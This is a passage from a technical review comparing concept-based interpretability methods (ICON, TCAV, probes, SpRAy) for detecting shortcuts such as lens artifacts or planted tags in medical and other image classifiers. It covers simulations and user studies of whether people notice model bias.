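4. Within each pair, rank the concepts by their squared weights. The top concept gets credit for all the variance it can explain, and each later one gets credit only for what it adds.
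5. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs.

The fourth step determines what happens to correlated concepts. Suppose a layer has a single activation, and two concepts, A and B, have a correlation of 0.6. In the first case, the activation depends on A and noise. In the second, it depends equally on A and B, but A happens to rank slightly higher in the audit pictures.

| Method | Only A matters | Both matter equally |
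|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone | A 80%, B 29% | A 64%, B 64% |
| Each concept added last | A 51%, B 0% | A 16%, B 16% |
| ICON | A 80%, B 0% | A 64%, B 16% |

ICON gives the right answer in the first case. In the second, it gives A four times as much credit as B, and a slightly different set of pictures could reverse the order. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that no method can divide shared variance uniquely. They chose this rule because it reduces false alarms, at the risk that the analyst overlooks B.

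### A hundred candidate concepts

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated pictures containing simple shapes. They specified how 100 concepts relate to the picture and the outcome. Only 15 affect the picture and can therefore influence the model. Two of these are confounders, which also affect the outcome, and the other 13 are visible but irrelevant to the outcome. Of the remaining 85 concepts, 60 are correlated with one of the 15, three affect only the outcome and 22 are unrelated to everything.

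The true importance of a concept z in a layer with activations H is the share of variance that results from setting z to its different values:

true importance = Var( E[ H | do(z) ] ) / Var( H )

The researchers trained 90 networks and gave every method 500 pictures and 30 of the 100 concepts. They scaled the true importances and the estimated importances to each add up to 1, then measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between them. An error of 0.22 means that 22% of the importance went to the wrong concepts.

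| Layer | ICON's error | Best other method's error |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

At the last hidden layer and the logit, the best of the seven other methods was the one that adds each concept last. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave the irrelevant ones increased by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance ICON gave them increased by a factor of at most 1.2. When the researchers supplied all 100 concepts, ICON's error at the last hidden layer stayed near 0.20, while the other methods' errors rose to between 0.40 and 0.85. About 250 labelled pictures were enough for a stable result with 30 concepts.

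The researchers were testing their own method, and the simulation suits it. They drew the 15 relevant concepts independently of one another, so no two correlated concepts both mattered. Any listed concept correlated with a relevant one was itself irrelevant, as in the first column of the invented example. The true values were also shares of variance, like ICON's scores, while probes and CAVs measure other things. Rane and colleagues note that this difference in scale partly explains those methods' errors.

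More importantly, a concept can account for much of a hidden layer's variance and still have little effect on the output. The 13 visible but irrelevant concepts together had between 72% and 84% of the true importance at the second-to-last hidden layer, but only 1% to 2% at the logit. Even a method that recovered the hidden layer's values perfectly would therefore credit most of the variance to concepts that barely affect the logit. The shares measure what a layer encodes. They approximate what the model uses only at the logit, which is also the one layer where ICON had no advantage. The researchers recommend following each concept through all the layers to the output instead of relying on any single layer.

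### A lens the model never saw

The next test used real photographs of skin lesions. Rane and colleagues removed the 795 pictures that showed the edge of a microscope lens. They then trained one classifier on the remaining pictures and nine on versions with an artificial lens edge inserted into 10% to 90% of the melanoma pictures. They measured each model's reliance on the lens edge by comparing its accuracy on test pictures with and without the artifact. The artifact raised accuracy by 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points.

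At the output, ICON's score for the lens rose from about 0% in the clean model to 43% in the model with the strongest shortcut. These percentages are shares of only the variance explained by the nine listed artifacts and nine listed diagnoses. Both the clean model and the model trained with lenses in 40% of melanomas encoded the lens in their early layers, but only the second still encoded it near the output.

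The researchers then looked for false alarms. They kept the clean model and changed only the audit pictures, raising the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation, to as much as 12%, and the scores of both kinds of CAV stayed high and fluctuated. Results were similar with a timestamp that was absent from every model's training data. As its correlation with the lens rose to 0.95, ICON's score again stayed below 1%, while the score from ordinary CAVs varied between 0.5% and 11%. The score from the pattern CAVs of Pahde and colleagues stayed at about 9%. Pahde and Dreyer also co-wrote the ICON paper.

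The CAV scores can change even when the model doesn't, because the analyst trains the CAVs on the audit pictures, where the lens becomes correlated with melanoma.

But it is only an assumption that the clean model doesn't respond to the lens. A network that has never seen a black rim around a picture could still react to one. Inserting the lens into ordinary photographs and recording the clean model's logits would show whether it does. Converting the scores to percentages also affects the comparison, since an equal split among 18 concepts and diagnoses would give each 5.6%, but the false alarms remained without this conversion.

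ICON could also miss a real shortcut if the lens and the diagnosis almost always occur together, because it then assigns nearly all the importance to whichever has the larger weight. The models with different shortcut strengths were all audited on pictures in which the correlation between lens and diagnosis was only 0.30, so this test didn't cover the most difficult case.

### Brain scans without a known answer

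Rane and colleagues also audited two models of brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large medical study. Neither model had a planted cue, so the researchers checked the results against other evidence.

The first model predicted which participants were binge drinkers with 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed the model's output mainly to the participant's sex and hardly at all to drinking. The linear probe also gave high scores to drinking, body mass index and past addiction. A new model, trained on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, was only 53.3% accurate. This supports the suspicion that the first model relied on sex, but only indirectly, because the result comes from a different model than the one audited.

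The second model estimated people's age from their scans, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variation in the estimates to actual age and less than 1% to the other 30 concepts combined, leaving 22% unexplained by any concept on the list. The probe's highest scores after age were for employment status, sex and reaction time. Retired people are mostly older, so an accurate age estimate reveals something about employment even if the model has learned nothing about jobs.

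To decide between these results, the researchers took the top five concepts from each method, eight in total, and ran two checks:

- They selected participants so that a concept no longer correlated with age, and compared the model's error with that for a matched group in which the correlation remained. If the model used the concept as a proxy for age, its error should grow. They could do this for six concepts, and none showed a significant change.
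- They predicted both the model's estimate and the concept from age and the other seven concepts, then tested whether the remaining errors were correlated. Three concepts passed: the date of the scan, reaction time and frequency of drinking. These were ICON's top three.

Neither check supported the concepts that only the probe had ranked highly. But the second check agrees with ICON partly by design, because both measure what a concept adds once the others are taken into account. The effects were also tiny, with ICON's shares between 0.1% and 0.4%. Neither check changed anything in a scan. Rane and colleagues describe ICON as observational and recommend following it up with targeted tests.

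### Cues that nobody listed

Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder problem of a shortcut that the analyst doesn't suspect. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognize dog breeds. They inserted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background into the pictures of one class. They then applied TCAV, four kinds of heatmap, and a method that ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction.

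In direct tests of the planted cue, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but was less successful at detecting the blur. It raised no false alarms for the normal models. Heatmaps were less reliable because they often highlighted the tag even when the model didn't use it. TCAV's good result is consistent with its false alarms in the skin-cancer study, because the researchers there deliberately made the concept and the diagnosis occur together in the audit pictures.

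To imitate an analyst who doesn't know about the tag, they compared a normal and a spurious bone-age model using only TCAV scores for the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and finger joints. The two sets of scores were not significantly different. A radiologist might therefore see a sensible set of medical concepts and approve a model that follows the tag. (The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but an analyst with only one model would have even less to go on.)

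An automatic search could add cues to the list, but the one Adebayo and colleagues tried, which groups similar image segments, isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples. It was ineffective for the stripes and for the blurred background, which has no outline to cut along. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues and argues that some may be effective.

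ICON's unexplained share could warn that a concept is missing from the list, but it doesn't show which one, and it also includes listed concepts that the layer encodes nonlinearly. In the skin-cancer classifiers, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer, even in the clean model. At the output, it was about 55% for the clean model and 42% for the one with lenses in 40% of melanomas, where the lens was on the list. An analyst who saw only these numbers would have been more suspicious of the clean model. A more useful test would be to leave the lens off the list and check whether the unexplained share rises noticeably.

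Another option, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), looks for groups of pictures that the model handles differently. It computes a heatmap for each of many pictures and sorts the heatmaps into clusters. If a model recognizes some horses by their shape and others by a copyright notice in the corner, the heatmaps for the two groups should end up in different clusters. A person can then look at each cluster and name the cue.

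Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy while comparing methods for correcting models that rely on shortcuts. Most of these methods need group labels, which record both a picture's class and whether it contains the shortcut. The researchers ran the methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They used small datasets with very strong shortcuts to imitate medical work. SpRAy had trouble with complex cues and very small groups, so it was least reliable when few pictures lacked the shortcut, which is when a model is most likely to depend on it.

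The same shortage makes it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. If 2% of the pictures in a 500-picture validation set lack the shortcut, the analyst has ten pictures on which to judge the corrected model, and each one changes the accuracy for that group by 10 percentage points. Delzer and Bender conclude that this makes choosing between corrected models unreliable. Correction methods that used explanations generally did better than those that didn't. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited pictures to the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Bender helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

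### Whether people notice the bias

A correct score helps only if the person reading it draws the right conclusion. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to assess models that classify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told some participants which kinds of shortcut might be present. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

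| Participants saw | Not told: normal model | Not told: spurious model | Told: normal model | Told: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had TCAV scores and knew about the possible shortcuts rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that concept scores help when the user already suspects the cue. However, participants with TCAV scores gave the spurious model a median rating one point lower than the other model, whether or not they had been warned. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, so it may have made participants stricter without helping them tell the models apart.

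A recommendation is also an indirect measure of what someone has noticed. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people considered a model fit for use even when they knew that it was biased. For their main study of 240 people, they therefore asked which attributes of Peeky and Stretchy were relevant to the model, and compared the answers with the measured effects. Each participant saw one of three explanations:

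- a plain grid of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by the model's logit
- rows of generated pictures in which an animal gradually changes until the model classifies it differently
- concepts that an algorithm had found in the network's activations, each illustrated by example pictures with the relevant region highlighted

People did better with the plain grid than with the concepts. They did about as well overall with the generated pictures as with the grid, and identified some attributes more accurately with the pictures. The task was not trivial with the grid, since participants in an earlier study of 50 people struggled to find both planted biases using it.

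This is evidence against automatically discovered concepts more than against TCAV. The concepts had no names, so participants had to work out what each set of examples had in common, and the concepts' correlations with the logit were only between 0.21 and 0.34. A TCAV test of "red animal" would have checked for one of the biases directly, but somebody would first have had to think of colour. Sorting pictures by the model's output doesn't require anyone to guess the cue first. Sixt and colleagues point out that Twitter users looked at how the site's algorithm cropped their pictures and discovered that it favoured white people over people of colour.
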